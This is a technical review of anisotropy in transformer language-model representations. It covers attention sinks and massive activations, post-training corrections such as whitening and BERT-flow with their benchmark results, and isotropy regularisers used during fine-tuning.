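An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention in many heads regardless of its meaning. Normalisation helps turn tokens with massive activations into sinks. For example, if a hidden state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,000 and the rest around 1, normalisation rescales it to length 64, which shrinks the large entry to about 64 and the others to about 0.03. This removes almost everything that distinguished the token from others with massive activations, so they all enter the attention step as nearly the same vector, and a head gives them nearly the same key in every text.

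A head can then learn queries that lie close to this key. The sink's key has a large component along the average query, so q̄·vⱼ is large for the sink and small for other tokens. In this respect, query offsets and attention sinks are two descriptions of the same arrangement, though Godey and colleagues worked with BERT and did not look for sinks.

Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing to contribute. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the values of the first token as close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. In the six models they compared, sinks appeared at the same depth as the massive activations. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, both appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000. Removing the source of the massive activations from LLaMA3 8B reduced the share of heads with a sink from at least 85% to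 zero.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached a different result by retraining. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed one part of the design or training at a time:

| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
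| Learned gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward networks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

With the bounded function, massive activations nearly disappeared but sinks became more common. When the loss covered only late positions, most sinks disappeared and the largest activation grew tenfold. So neither phenomenon requires the other. This is compatible with the experiment on LLaMA3 8B, because a trained model depends on the mechanism it learned, but a model trained without massive activations can learn a different one. The gate, which lets a head reduce its output depending on the current hidden state, removed most of the sinks and massive activations without raising perplexity. This supports the idea that sinks are a substitute for switching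 a head off.

### What massive activations do to the geometry

Massive activations can dominate the variance of a sample, as earlier examples showed, but they have almost no direct effect on the average cosine between random pairs. They could affect it indirectly by giving the other tokens a common offset. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises Sun, Chen and colleagues' finding that the values from tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to every other token's output, as a bias term would. If the sink's values are as small as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe, a single head adds little to this offset, but the contributions of many heads and layers could add up.

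The retrained models could show how much of the cone comes from this route. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured their perplexity, sinks and largest activation, but not the average cosine between ordinary tokens. If sinks cause much of the offset, that average should be lower in the gated model than in the baseline.

### Frequent tokens and nearly flat neighbourhoods

Bernas and colleagues begin by observing that training moves the embeddings of frequent tokens less than those of rare ones. They tracked each token's embedding across checkpoints after the initial phase of training and calculated its mean distance from its average position. The correlation between this distance and the logarithm of the token's frequency was about −0.5 in Pythia and SmolLM2, but about −0.2 and +0.1 in the two EuroBERT models. They treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same pattern and suggest that its balanced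 mixture of languages and its masked-word training weaken the effect. However, the +0.1 correlation in the larger EuroBERT model has the wrong sign, so that model offers little support for the pattern.

The optimiser account predicts something similar, because Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens. Movement between checkpoints also differs from variation between contexts, since the embedding of "the" may hardly change late in training while its hidden states vary widely from sentence to sentence.

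The geometric argument assumes that the vectors near a token's average position lie close to a smooth curved surface. A small enough piece of such a surface is nearly flat. On a circle of radius 1, a step of length 0.1 moves a point 0.1 along the tangent (the straight line that touches the circle at the starting point) and only 0.005 away from it. A step of length 1 moves it 0.84 along the tangent and 0.46 away. For short steps of length t, movement along the tangent is roughly proportional to t and movement away from it to t². Vectors that stay close to their average position therefore vary almost entirely along the surface's tangent directions.

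Bernas and colleagues then consider how training uses these vectors. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of products δxᵀ, where x is the centred input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the inputs have only a small component away from the tangent directions, so does the gradient. Training would then adjust the weights mainly along the tangent directions and strengthen those directions in later layers, which would concentrate subsequent gradients in them even more.

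The derivation has a gap here. It shows that the tangent part of the gradient is at most of order t and the remainder at most of order t², but these bounds don't establish its conclusion that the ratio of the remainder to the tangent part is of order t. The tangent part could be much smaller than its bound, for instance if contributions from different contexts cancel. Bernas and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, and restrict the whole argument to small distances and early training.

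Even if every step holds, the argument explains only why the vectors around one token might vary in few directions. Different tokens could have different tangent directions, which together might fill the space. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the directions of frequent tokens spread to others through the shared weights. Because the argument concerns only deviations from a token's average position, it explains uneven variance but not the common offset.

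### The test with control directions

Bernas and colleagues tested the claim about gradients in ten models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each model, they chose 24 tokens across four frequency bands. At several layers, they took each token's hidden states from early checkpoints and found the top 4 to 12 principal components. They used these in place of the tangent directions, which nobody can observe. They then computed gradients on other texts and compared the gradient's squared size per direction along these components with its squared size per direction along an equal number of directions at right angles to them.

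The gradients were much larger in the fitted directions than in the control directions. In EuroBERT-610M, the ratio between them ranged from 11 to 69 across layers early in training, and it was higher in several decoders. In many cases, none of 20 random sets of control directions had gradients as large as those in the fitted directions. Late in training, the ratio in EuroBERT-610M's middle layer fell from 21 to 2.3. Bernas and colleagues report that the ratio generally fell, but in ModernCamemBERT it rose at three of the four points they measured, from 66 to 337 in the middle layer.

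The ratio is large partly because of how the directions are chosen. The gradient is a sum of products δxᵀ, and the fitted directions are the ones along which x varies most. Even if δ were random noise unrelated to the input, the gradient would be larger in those directions, in proportion to their variance. If 12 of 1,024 directions hold 90% of the variance, their average variance is about 760 times that of the rest, so noise alone would produce a ratio of about 760. The controls match the number of directions but not their variance. Shuffling the δ vectors among the inputs would give a baseline that keeps the variance but removes any link to the loss.

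Bernas and colleagues also removed the fitted directions from the gradient and recalculated IsoScore*. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M, this raised the score by 24% early in training and 1.8% late in training, while removing control directions made almost no difference. This test has the same limitation, and it measures the anisotropy of gradients, not of hidden states.

A supplementary analysis of how the embeddings actually moved gives better evidence about the effect of token frequency. Early in the training of Pythia-160M, the movements of the common token "the" were 59 times as concentrated in their main directions as expected by chance, compared with 1.9 times for the rare token "Dual". But in OLMo-1B, the figures were similar for the common "for" (16) and the rare "robust" (15), so frequency doesn't always make a difference.

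### How the explanations fit together

Most of these causes can operate in the same model, because they affect different vectors. The push on rare tokens and Adam's uneven step sizes affect token embeddings, while massive activations affect the hidden states of a few tokens in the middle layers. Query offsets and sinks could explain why a model keeps an offset once it has one, particularly if its queries have no bias term, so that they can get an offset only from their input.

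The explanations predict different effects from changing a model. If rare tokens were the main cause, a byte vocabulary would largely remove the cone, but the results for ByT5 and CANINE-c count against this. If attention were the main cause, models without it would have no cone. Mamba-130M has no attention, yet its raw states form an extremely narrow cone. The results for syntactic smoothing also count against attention as the only cause, because that method changes the training loss but not the attention mechanism. The account by Bernas and colleagues predicts less concentration when word frequencies are more even. EuroBERT fits this, but it also differs from the decoders in its training objective and two-way attention.

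The optimiser affects massive activations as well as embeddings. In the retrained 7-billion-parameter models, the largest activation ranged from 1,855 to 3,818 depending on how long Adam averaged the squared gradients. It more than tripled without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Timing does little to distinguish between the explanations, because early in training, rare embeddings drift apart, massive activations appear, and average queries and keys begin to align.

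If "inherent" means that every trained transformer has a narrow cone in every layer, MiT and the final layers of the large Pythia models are counterexamples. The word is easier to defend if it describes a tendency. An untrained block raises the average cosine slightly, and standard training often raises it much further, but the normalisation, the attention mechanism and the loss can each change the outcome. The layer also matters, since Pythia-6.9B develops massive activations and attention sinks like other decoders but has no narrow cone in its final layer.

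## Correcting the vectors after training

Researchers can correct a copy of the vectors without changing the model, whatever causes the cone. They did this first for word vectors and later for sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector, usually the average of its hidden states. Most of the experiments used BERT or similar models released between 2018 and 2020.

### The algorithms

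The simplest correction is centring. All-but-the-top, the method of Mu and Viswanath, also deletes the dominant directions:

1. Subtract the mean: x̃ = x − m.
2. Find the principal components u₁, u₂, … of the centred vectors.
3. Remove the first D of them: x′ = x̃ − Σ (uᵢ · x̃) uᵢ.

The published algorithm has x instead of x̃ in the last dot product, which is probably a mistake because it would give the output a new offset. Mu and Viswanath suggest removing about D = d/100 directions, or 3 for vectors with 300 entries. Their method removes the strongest directions, whereas dimensionality reduction normally removes the weakest. They justify this by showing that the top two components of their word vectors largely reflect word frequency.

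Whitening keeps every direction but gives them all the same variance. Write the covariance matrix as C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal matrix Λ holds their variances. The whitened vector is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − m)

Uᵀ rotates the centred vector onto the principal components, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 1, and two centred vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which lowers their cosine from 0.98 to 0. Some versions keep only the components with the largest variances, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) does. This reduces storage and avoids magnifying the directions with the least variance, which may be mostly noise.

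Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the linear map with an invertible neural network. Their method, BERT-flow, trains a map g from sentence embeddings to new vectors by maximising the average over sentences of

log p(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

where p is the density of a standard normal distribution. The first term draws the vectors towards the origin. The second measures how much the map expands volume around x, and it stops the vectors from collapsing to a point. Invertibility comes from the network's design: a typical step adds a learned function of one half of the vector to the other half, and subtracting the same amount undoes it.

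If BERT-flow's map g were restricted to a linear map plus a shift, the best solution would be whitening, apart from an arbitrary rotation. BERT-flow is therefore a nonlinear generalisation of whitening. *Kernel-Whitening* (2022) points out that whitening removes only linear correlations, while flows are slow to train and fit poorly on tiny datasets.

Rajaee and Pilehvar's cluster-wise correction centres each k-means cluster, as described earlier, and also removes the cluster's dominant directions. Centring erases the differences between cluster centres. For example, if two clusters on a line have means 10 and 20, the points 11 and 21 both become 1. This is useful if the clusters reflect something irrelevant, such as word frequency, but harmful if they reflect the topic. Their later paper, *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021), reports that the method brought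 large gains in both isotropy and performance for pre-trained models.

### Sentence similarity

In the standard benchmarks, people rate how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. Researchers then correlate these ratings with the cosines between the sentence embeddings. The scores below are these correlations multiplied by 100.

Mu and Viswanath made sentence embeddings by averaging word vectors. Their correction raised the average score from 60.9 to 61.5 for word2vec and from 49.2 to 56.8 for GloVe, which was much less isotropic to begin with. When they compared single words, the average gains over seven datasets were 1.0 points for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe, though GloVe got worse on one dataset.

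Word analogy scores improved by at most half a point. An analogy is solved by finding the word whose vector is closest to v(b) − v(a) + v(c). Mu and Viswanath suggest that the subtraction already cancels the mean, but this is only partly true because adding v(c) brings the mean back.

The following table gives averages for BERT and related models over the same seven sentence datasets. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

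| Study | Model | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BERT-base | Flow fitted to benchmark sentences | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| | BERT-large | Flow fitted to benchmark sentences | 62.6 | 70.8 |
| | BERT-base | Flow fitted to NLI sentences | 63.7 | 65.4 |
| | BERT-large | Flow fitted to NLI sentences | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| | BERT-base, trained on NLI labels | Flow fitted to benchmark sentences | 74.5 | 77.4 |
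| | BERT-large, trained on NLI labels | Flow fitted to benchmark sentences | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | BERT-base | Whitening | 63.0 | 67.8 |
| | RoBERTa-base | Whitening | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| | DistilBERT | Whitening | 64.1 | 68.3 |
| | LaBSE | Whitening | 71.6 | 71.7 |

The whitening results come from *WhiteningBERT* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which compared whitened BERT with the flow fitted to NLI sentences. Whitened BERT scored higher, 67.8 to 65.4. But the paper's formula computes the mean and covariance from the same sentences it transforms, so the fairer comparison is with the flow fitted to benchmark sentences, which scored 69.6.

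The larger gains from BERT-flow depend on fitting the flow to the test sentences, although without their ratings. For BERT-base, fitting it to other text instead reduced the gain from 5.9 points to 1.7. *TSDAE* (2021) reports that an independent implementation reproduced the published BERT-flow results, so they are probably not an artefact of the original code.

Simple corrections achieved most of the flow's improvement. On the STS-B benchmark, Li and colleagues started from a score of 47.3 for BERT-base's last layer. Standardising each coordinate raised it to 55.5, deleting the top ten directions raised it to 60.4, and standardising and deleting six directions together raised it to 63.5. The flow reached 65.6. They attribute its lead to useful information that is lost when directions are deleted.

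Other choices mattered as much as isotropy. When Huang and colleagues averaged BERT's last layer, it scored 56.0. Combining that layer with the first raised the score to 63.0, and whitening then added a smaller gain. Whitening lowered the scores of all four models on SICK, one of the seven datasets, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a consistent improvement. BERT's score there fell from 63.8 to 60.3, and LaBSE's fell from 68.4 to 63.3.

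The gains are likely due in part to uncorrected cosines depending too much on shared wording. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" differ by one word, so a measure based on wording gives them a high similarity. Li and colleagues compared similarity scores with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. Human ratings correlated with edit distance at −0.25, BERT's cosines at −0.50, and cosines after the flow at −0.28.

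### Dense retrieval

A dense retrieval system represents queries and documents as vectors and ranks documents by their similarity to the query. Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, studied two BERT-based systems. RepBERT uses one vector for each query or document, while ColBERT keeps a vector for every token and adds up cosines between token vectors. Jung and colleagues trained both systems for ranking, then applied whitening or a flow to their vectors. They fitted these corrections to training data, so the test set did not influence them.

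The table shows results for token-by-token corrections on three document collections. The measure, NDCG@10, is 1 when the ten highest-ranked documents are in the best possible order. The flow is Glow, the design that BERT-flow simplified.

| System and collection | Uncorrected | Whitening | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT, MS-MARCO | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.638 |
| ColBERT, Robust04 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 0.412 |
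| ColBERT, ClueWeb09b | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| RepBERT, MS-MARCO | 0.330 | 0.388 | 0.365 |
| RepBERT, Robust04 | 0.344 | 0.373 | 0.371 |
| RepBERT, ClueWeb09b | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.233 |

The gains are not proportional to the increase in isotropy. On MS-MARCO, an older flow called NICE raised ColBERT's isotropy ratio only from 0.611 to 0.636, yet the model's ranking score rose to 0.622. Whitening raised the ratio to 0.918, but the ranking score was only 0.008 higher than with NICE. Part of the benefit may therefore come from another effect of the transformations.

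Jung and colleagues also tested systems on collections outside their training data. The flow raised the Robust04 score of ColBERT trained on MS-MARCO from 0.343 to 0.429, above the 0.402 of an uncorrected system trained on Robust04 itself. This is less surprising than they suggest, because whitening also raised the system trained on Robust04 to 0.423, and MS-MARCO provided about fifty times as many training examples. On ClueWeb09b, the MS-MARCO system was already ahead before any correction (0.296 against 0.288).

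The experiments re-ranked given candidate documents but did not search whole collections. Jung and colleagues also simplified the systems by scoring RepBERT with cosines instead of its usual dot products and by leaving out ColBERT's final projection layer. That layer is a trained linear map that might have learned to suppress dominant directions without any later correction.

### Clustering and classification

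The main evidence against correcting anisotropy comes from clustering. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) applied different transformations to text representations and compared isotropy with the quality of the resulting clusters. Holmström and colleagues summarise the result as showing that anisotropy has a limited impact on how expressive the representations are for clustering. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) read it more strongly, as showing that encouraging high anisotropy produces high-quality clusters. Even the weaker reading is evidence against the view that a cone must be corrected before texts can be clustered.

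Whitening can make clusters harder to find because the distance between clusters adds to the variance that whitening scales down. Suppose two equally large clusters have centres at −5 and +5 along one of 100 directions, and the points in each cluster have variance 1 in every direction. The average squared distance between two points is 200 within a cluster and 300 between clusters. The total variance along the separating direction is 26, so whitening shrinks the squared gap between the centres from 100 to about 3.8. The average squared distance is then about 198 within a cluster and 202 between clusters, and k-means would have trouble telling the clusters apart. All-but-the-top with D = 1 would remove the separating direction, and with it the gap between the clusters.

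Mickus and colleagues claim more generally that a set of vectors cannot be isotropic and also contain well-defined clusters. They argue that IsoScore increases with the distances between all points, whereas clusters require short distances between points with the same label. But IsoScore depends only on the proportions between the variances, and the researchers acknowledge that their derivation ignores the denominator that accounts for this.

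Hidden states with d coordinates can form tight clusters and still have equal variance in all d directions. This happens, for example, when there are d + 1 equally large clusters whose centres are all the same distance apart. Tight clustering does conflict with equal variance when there are few clusters, because k cluster centres span at most k − 1 directions. This is the case for most classification tasks, which have far fewer labels than a hidden state has coordinates.

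An experiment by Mickus and colleagues fits this narrower claim. On four tasks, they adjusted word and sentence vectors directly so that a linear classifier could label them better. Over 1,000 updates, the clusters became clearer as IsoScore fell, and the two were negatively correlated (−0.81 to −0.98). They did not test on held-out data.

For classification, the evidence is mixed. Mu and Viswanath corrected word vectors before feeding them to four types of neural network and found higher accuracy in most of 40 comparisons. They tried several values of D and reported the best, which favours the corrected vectors. The gains averaged only 0.3 points for convolutional networks but 4.8 for simple recurrent networks, which are hard to train. The largest gain was on film reviews, where accuracy rose from 53% to 76%. The uncorrected network had hardly learned the task, so the correction probably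 helped it train rather than adding information. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) advises against whitening for classification and reports that its effect on sentence similarity varies from model to model.

### Why cosine changes but a linear probe need not

A linear probe computes a score w · x + b and makes its decision from that score. Let z = W(x − m) be a correction with an invertible matrix W. For full whitening, W is Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. Then

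w · x + b = (W⁻ᵀw) · z + (b + w · m)

z · z′ = (x − m)ᵀ WᵀW (x′ − m) = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x′ − m), for whitening

The first line shows that every linear probe on the original vectors has an equivalent on the corrected ones, with different weights and a different constant, that gives each input the same score as the original probe. Every probe on the corrected vectors likewise has an equivalent on the originals, so the best achievable accuracy is the same before and after correction. The second line shows that correction changes the dot product between two vectors, and cosine similarity has no trainable weights to compensate for that change.

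Some probes include whitening in their formula. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes a probe that separates true from false statements using the score θ · Σ⁻¹x, where x is a statement's hidden state, θ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, and Σ is a covariance matrix. This score equals the dot product of θ and x after both are whitened. Whitening the data beforehand can therefore change the score only by a constant.

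The algebra explains much of the pattern in the results. Cosine similarity can't reweight directions, so its rankings improve when the correction weakens a misleading direction and get worse when it weakens an informative one. A classifier that can weight directions freely can ignore a misleading one without the correction.

### Where the argument stops

Whitening doesn't change which decisions a linear probe can make, but it can change which ones training finds. Many probes are trained with regularisation that penalises the squared length of w. To make its score vary by 1 along a direction with standard deviation s, a probe needs a weight of 1/s, which adds 1/s² to the penalty. This adds 0.0001 for a direction with standard deviation 100, and 100 for one with standard deviation 0.1. After whitening, both penalties are 1. Regularisation on the original vectors therefore favours high-variance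 directions, and whitening removes that advantage. This should help when the relevant content lies in low-variance directions, as with language identity in Qwen3-8B, but cause overfitting when those directions contain mostly noise.

Limited training has a similar effect, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions with high variance. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) notes that whitening typically speeds up training and helps a model use directions with low variance, but can also reduce or prevent generalisation. If there are fewer training examples than coordinates, many sets of weights can fit the labels perfectly, and the scale of the directions affects which set results from training.

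A useful whitening map needs many more vectors than coordinates, because whitening fitted to too few vectors can erase all similarity information. Suppose someone takes N vectors with more than N coordinates, computes the mean and covariance from those vectors alone, and whitens every direction in which they vary. Each pair then has a cosine of exactly −1/(N − 1), whatever the original vectors were. For 500 sentences with 768 coordinates each, every cosine would be about −0.002.

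Nearest-neighbour methods and k-means don't learn how much weight to give each direction, so they are as sensitive to whitening as cosine similarity is. Centring doesn't affect them if they use Euclidean distance, but it can change which neighbours are closest by cosine similarity.

The equivalence also holds only if the correction is a single invertible linear map plus a shift. All-but-the-top and whitening with fewer components delete directions, and no probe can recover a property encoded only in those directions. The cluster-wise method can move different vectors to the same point. BERT-flow is invertible, so it preserves all the information, but it is nonlinear, so classes that were linearly separable before it may not be afterwards, or the reverse. Even when the information is preserved, a particular measure may not reflect it. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer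 Models* (2024) cites a finding that BERT-flow did worse on STS-B than plain averaging of BERT's hidden states with Euclidean distance instead of cosine.

### Embedding models trained with contrastive losses

Developers now usually train embedding models for the comparisons users will make. A contrastive loss pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. One common version divides the cosines between a text and several candidates by a fixed constant, applies a softmax, and rewards a high probability for the related candidate.

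This pushes the model to reduce a common offset. An offset shrinks the differences between cosines, and the softmax depends only on those differences. By the earlier formula, an average cosine of 0.9 between random pairs shrinks them to a tenth of their size, which makes it hard for the related text to get a high probability. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) adds whitening to contrastive training.

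Correction helps less when training has already shaped the sentence vectors. LaBSE, which was trained to rank translations of a sentence above other sentences, gained only 0.15 points on average from whitening. When Li and colleagues trained BERT on labelled NLI pairs, using a supervised but not contrastive objective, the gain from the flow fell from 5.9 to 2.9 points for BERT-base and from 8.2 to 2.6 for BERT-large. According to Mickus and colleagues, Rajaee and Pilehvar even found that enforcing isotropy hurt models fine-tuned for sentence similarity.

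Vectors trained for comparison can still benefit from correction, though. Jung and colleagues had already trained their retrieval systems for ranking, and whitening improved them further. Parupudi found that how well cosine works depends on the geometry of the vectors, not the training method. Removing the dominant directions improved cosine only for encoders that were anisotropic to begin with. For encoders whose vectors were well spread, including the fine-tuned models that developers commonly use for search, cosine was already the best parameter-free similarity measure.

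## Isotropy regularisers and task performance

An isotropy regulariser changes the model itself, because it adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λ · penalty

The penalty depends on how the vectors are spread, and λ sets its weight. (Coupled Adam also changes the geometry during training, but through the optimiser, and syntactic smoothing does so through the prediction targets.) Researchers have mostly judged these penalties by task performance. Results range from small gains to complete failures, depending on the penalty and the stage of training.

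### Penalties on the output embeddings

Gao and colleagues penalised the cosines between output embeddings. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, write this penalty as

(1/N²) · Σ ŵᵢ · ŵⱼ, summed over all pairs with i ≠ j

where N is the size of the vocabulary and ŵᵢ is the output embedding of token i, scaled to length 1. Like the average random cosine, the penalty depends only on the mean of the scaled embeddings, m̂, and doesn't respond to uneven variance. It equals |m̂|² − 1/N. Its gradient turns every embedding away from m̂ and vanishes once m̂ is zero.

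This identity partly answers an objection from Yu and colleagues, who argue that penalising all tokens over-regularises embeddings whose semantic relationships are already well trained. The penalty gives two similar embeddings, such as those of "cat" and "dog", nearly the same push, so they stay close together. However, it still moves frequent tokens along with rare ones.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, worked with the singular values of the output embedding matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . Their method pulls these values towards a curve that declines slowly. Ding and colleagues give two versions of the penalty:

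polynomial: Σ (σₖ − c₁ · k^γ)²

exponential: Σ (σₖ − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · k^γ))²

The constants c₁, c₂ and γ define the curve. In the polynomial version, γ must be negative for the curve to decline. With 768 coordinates, the target gives the leading direction 14% of the total squared length when γ is −0.5 and 0.4% when γ is −0.1. An equal split would give each direction 0.13%.

Spectrum control does not centre the embedding matrix first, so it acts on both offsets and dominant directions. Its targets are absolute numbers, so the penalty fixes the overall length of the embeddings as well as their spread. It can therefore force large changes on a model that starts far from the target curve.

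### Penalties on the hidden states

I-STAR, the regulariser from *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, acts on the hidden states and uses IsoScore*, the version of IsoScore for small batches:

penalty = 1 − IsoScore*(X, ζ, Σ_S)

X contains the batch's hidden states, pooled from all layers. Rudman and Eickhoff compute the reference covariance Σ_S from 250,000 hidden states and recompute it after every pass through the training data. Without Σ_S, performance fell by up to about 6%.

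I-STAR makes hidden states more isotropic when λ is positive, by rewarding a higher IsoScore*, and less isotropic when λ is negative. In a model with 768 coordinates, increasing the number of evenly used directions from 5 to 50 lowers the penalty by only 0.06.

Because the covariance calculation pools the layers and subtracts a single mean for all of them, differences between the layers' means count as variance. Training could lower the score by moving those means further apart, without changing the spread within any layer.

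Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025), in *Shrink the longest*, base their penalty on distances between points. It works as follows:

1. For each text in a batch, take the final hidden state of the first token, which BERT-type models use for classification. Handle each class separately.
2. Connect the points of a class by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins them all.
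3. Discard the links that a selection algorithm classifies as noise, always keeping the longest.
4. Divide each remaining length by their total to get shares pᵢ, and calculate the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
5. Subtract this entropy from the training loss, so that training increases it.

The entropy is highest when all the links have the same length. Four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 10 have links of length 1, 1 and 8. If no link is discarded, the entropy is 0.64, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three links. Training can raise the entropy by shrinking the long link relative to the others.

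But equal link lengths don't guarantee isotropy. Points spaced evenly along a straight line reach the maximum entropy, even though all their variance lies in one direction.

### Early gains and null results

Gao et al. and Wang et al. developed their penalties for language generation. Rudman and Eickhoff describe the gains from the cosine penalty as modest. Wang et al. reported that spectrum control made the embeddings more isotropic while preserving the model's capabilities.

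Ding and colleagues then tested both penalties during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pre-trained model to a task. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, and ran each experiment three times. They also fine-tuned multilingual BART for translation and BART for summarisation. The table shows some of the results. Higher scores are better throughout.

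| Model and task | No penalty | Cosine penalty | Spectrum control, polynomial | Spectrum control, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment (SST-2) | 91.44 | 90.71 | 90.86 | 91.21 |
| BERT, grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 53.16 | 46.94 | 0 | 0 |
| BERT, inference (MNLI) | 81.02 | 81.20 | 64.33 | 62.43 |
| BART, English to Romanian | 26.15 | 26.07 | 22.94 | 22.92 |
| BART, German to English | 22.81 | 23.03 | 16.27 | 16.24 |
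| BART, summarisation | 38.21 | 38.21 | 37.36 | 37.43 |

The GLUE experiments compare fine-tuned models with their modified versions almost 100 times. Only two of these comparisons showed a significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce. Fitting a flow like BERT-flow's during fine-tuning didn't consistently improve BERT's results either, and it made each pass through the data take 4.2 times as long.

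With spectrum control, each of the three encoders gave the same answer to every input on CoLA and on a sentence-similarity task, both of which have small training sets. On MNLI, which has a much larger training set, the average of 64.33 and standard deviation of 27.80 are consistent with two normal runs and one that fell to chance. The penalty may therefore disrupt the pre-trained embeddings so much that a model needs many updates to recover, and sometimes never does.

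Ding and colleagues see a negative relation between isotropy and performance, and advise against correcting isotropy to improve task results. Their translation experiments provide little evidence about moderate changes in isotropy, though. On an isotropy scale from 0 to 1, the output embeddings scored 0.88 both with and without the cosine penalty. Spectrum control raised the score to 1.00, but only by drastically changing a trained model. Wang and colleagues instead built the singular values into the model's parameters, so Ding and colleagues' poor results with spectrum control don't directly contradict theirs.

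The entropy penalty was gentler. Kudrjashov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on CoLA and on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. They averaged five runs:

| Model and task | Variance in the top component | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | 73% → 48% | 0.892 → 0.889 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 83% → 61% | 0.908 → 0.911 |
| BERT, CoLA | 66% → 47% | 0.575 → 0.588 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 70% → 51% | 0.608 → 0.609 |

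The top component's share fell by 19 to 25 percentage points in every case. Kudrjashov and colleagues report better task performance, but only BERT's gain on CoLA is clearly larger than the variation between runs. They also say that selecting links preserves useful clusters. Without this selection, the top component's share still fell by 14 to 19 points, and task scores stayed within 0.003 of those without a penalty. The main result is that fine-tuned encoders can become considerably less anisotropic with almost no loss in task performance.

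### Lowering isotropy in fine-tuned encoders

Rudman and Eickhoff compared I-STAR with the cosine penalty on BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. They fine-tuned each model on nine tasks, including sentiment, inference, sentence similarity and question answering, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Here they applied the cosine penalty to the last layer's hidden states instead of the output embeddings.

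For every model and task, I-STAR performed best with a negative λ, which makes the hidden states less isotropic. The table gives the change relative to ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over the nine tasks.

| Model | I-STAR, negative λ | Tasks improved | Cosine penalty | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | +0.50 | 6 | −1.33 | 2 |
| BERT | +0.31 | 8 | −0.44 | 3 |
| DistilBERT | +0.25 | 7 | −0.31 | 2 |

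Some of the gains are much larger than the variation between seeds. For example, BERT's question-answering score rose from 87.02 to 87.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11 between seeds. Many other gains are no larger than the seed variation. I-STAR also had an advantage in tuning, because Rudman and Eickhoff tried six values of λ and four of ζ for it but only one setting of the cosine penalty. If they chose the settings using the same data on which they reported results, I-STAR's best setting would look slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning even without a real effect.

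Increasing isotropy tended to reduce performance, most consistently on question answering, sentence similarity and one inference task. Increasing isotropy also raised the intrinsic dimension of the sentence vectors. Rudman and Eickhoff conclude that anisotropy is essential for performance on these tasks.

That conclusion is too strong, partly because positive and negative values of λ can't reduce the loss by the same amount. Suppose the pooled hidden states start with an IsoScore* of 0.01. With λ at −5, lowering the score can reduce the total loss by at most 0.05, because the score can't fall below 0. With λ at 5, raising the score can reduce the loss by almost 5, which creates a much stronger incentive to sacrifice task performance. A positive λ may therefore do harm because of the size of the change rather than its direction. Rudman and Eickhoff also point out that fine-tuning requires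 rapid changes in few steps, and suggest testing I-STAR in pre-training.

As the algebra predicts, the cosine penalty moved the mean of the hidden states towards zero, mostly in a single coordinate, and left IsoScore* between 0.004 and 0.007 on sentiment classification. The lower task scores are therefore evidence about the effect of removing an offset during fine-tuning, not evening out the variance.

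### Clusters and linear classification

Mickus and colleagues explain the negative results by extending their argument about isotropy and clusters to classification. They begin with the silhouette score, a measure of how well points cluster by label. For each point, let W be its average distance to others with the same label and B its average distance to points of the nearest other class:

silhouette = (B − W) / max(B, W)

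They simplify the goal of raising this score for the whole dataset to maximising

Σ s(x, y) · |x − y|²

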